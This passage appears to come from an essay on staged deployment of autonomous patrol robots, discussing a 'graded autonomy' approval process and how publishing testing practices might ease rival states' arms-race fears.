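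The same BABL AI report that warns against premature deployment also recommends testing weapons in real environments and deploying them gradually. It quotes a proposal for "graded autonomy", a staged approval process modelled on how hospitals gradually give junior doctors riskier tasks. An unarmed patrol with a narrow task, a tested stop and a fixed limit on risk fits these recommendations fairly well. Giving the patrol a loaded gun because it had completed 1,000 nights without one would be premature deployment.

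The effect on other states is harder to control, since two robots can look identical but run different software. A rival that sees sentries at a hundred depots may assume that the armed version is ready and hurry to catch up. Davidovic and Regan suggest that states publish how they test such weapons without revealing technical details, and perhaps let outsiders watch a system operate without seeing its code. For a single robot deep inside the country, a public statement that it carries no ammunition is probably enough. Before placing sentries along a border, the army should expect the rival to doubt any such statement and count the rival's likely response among the mission's risks.
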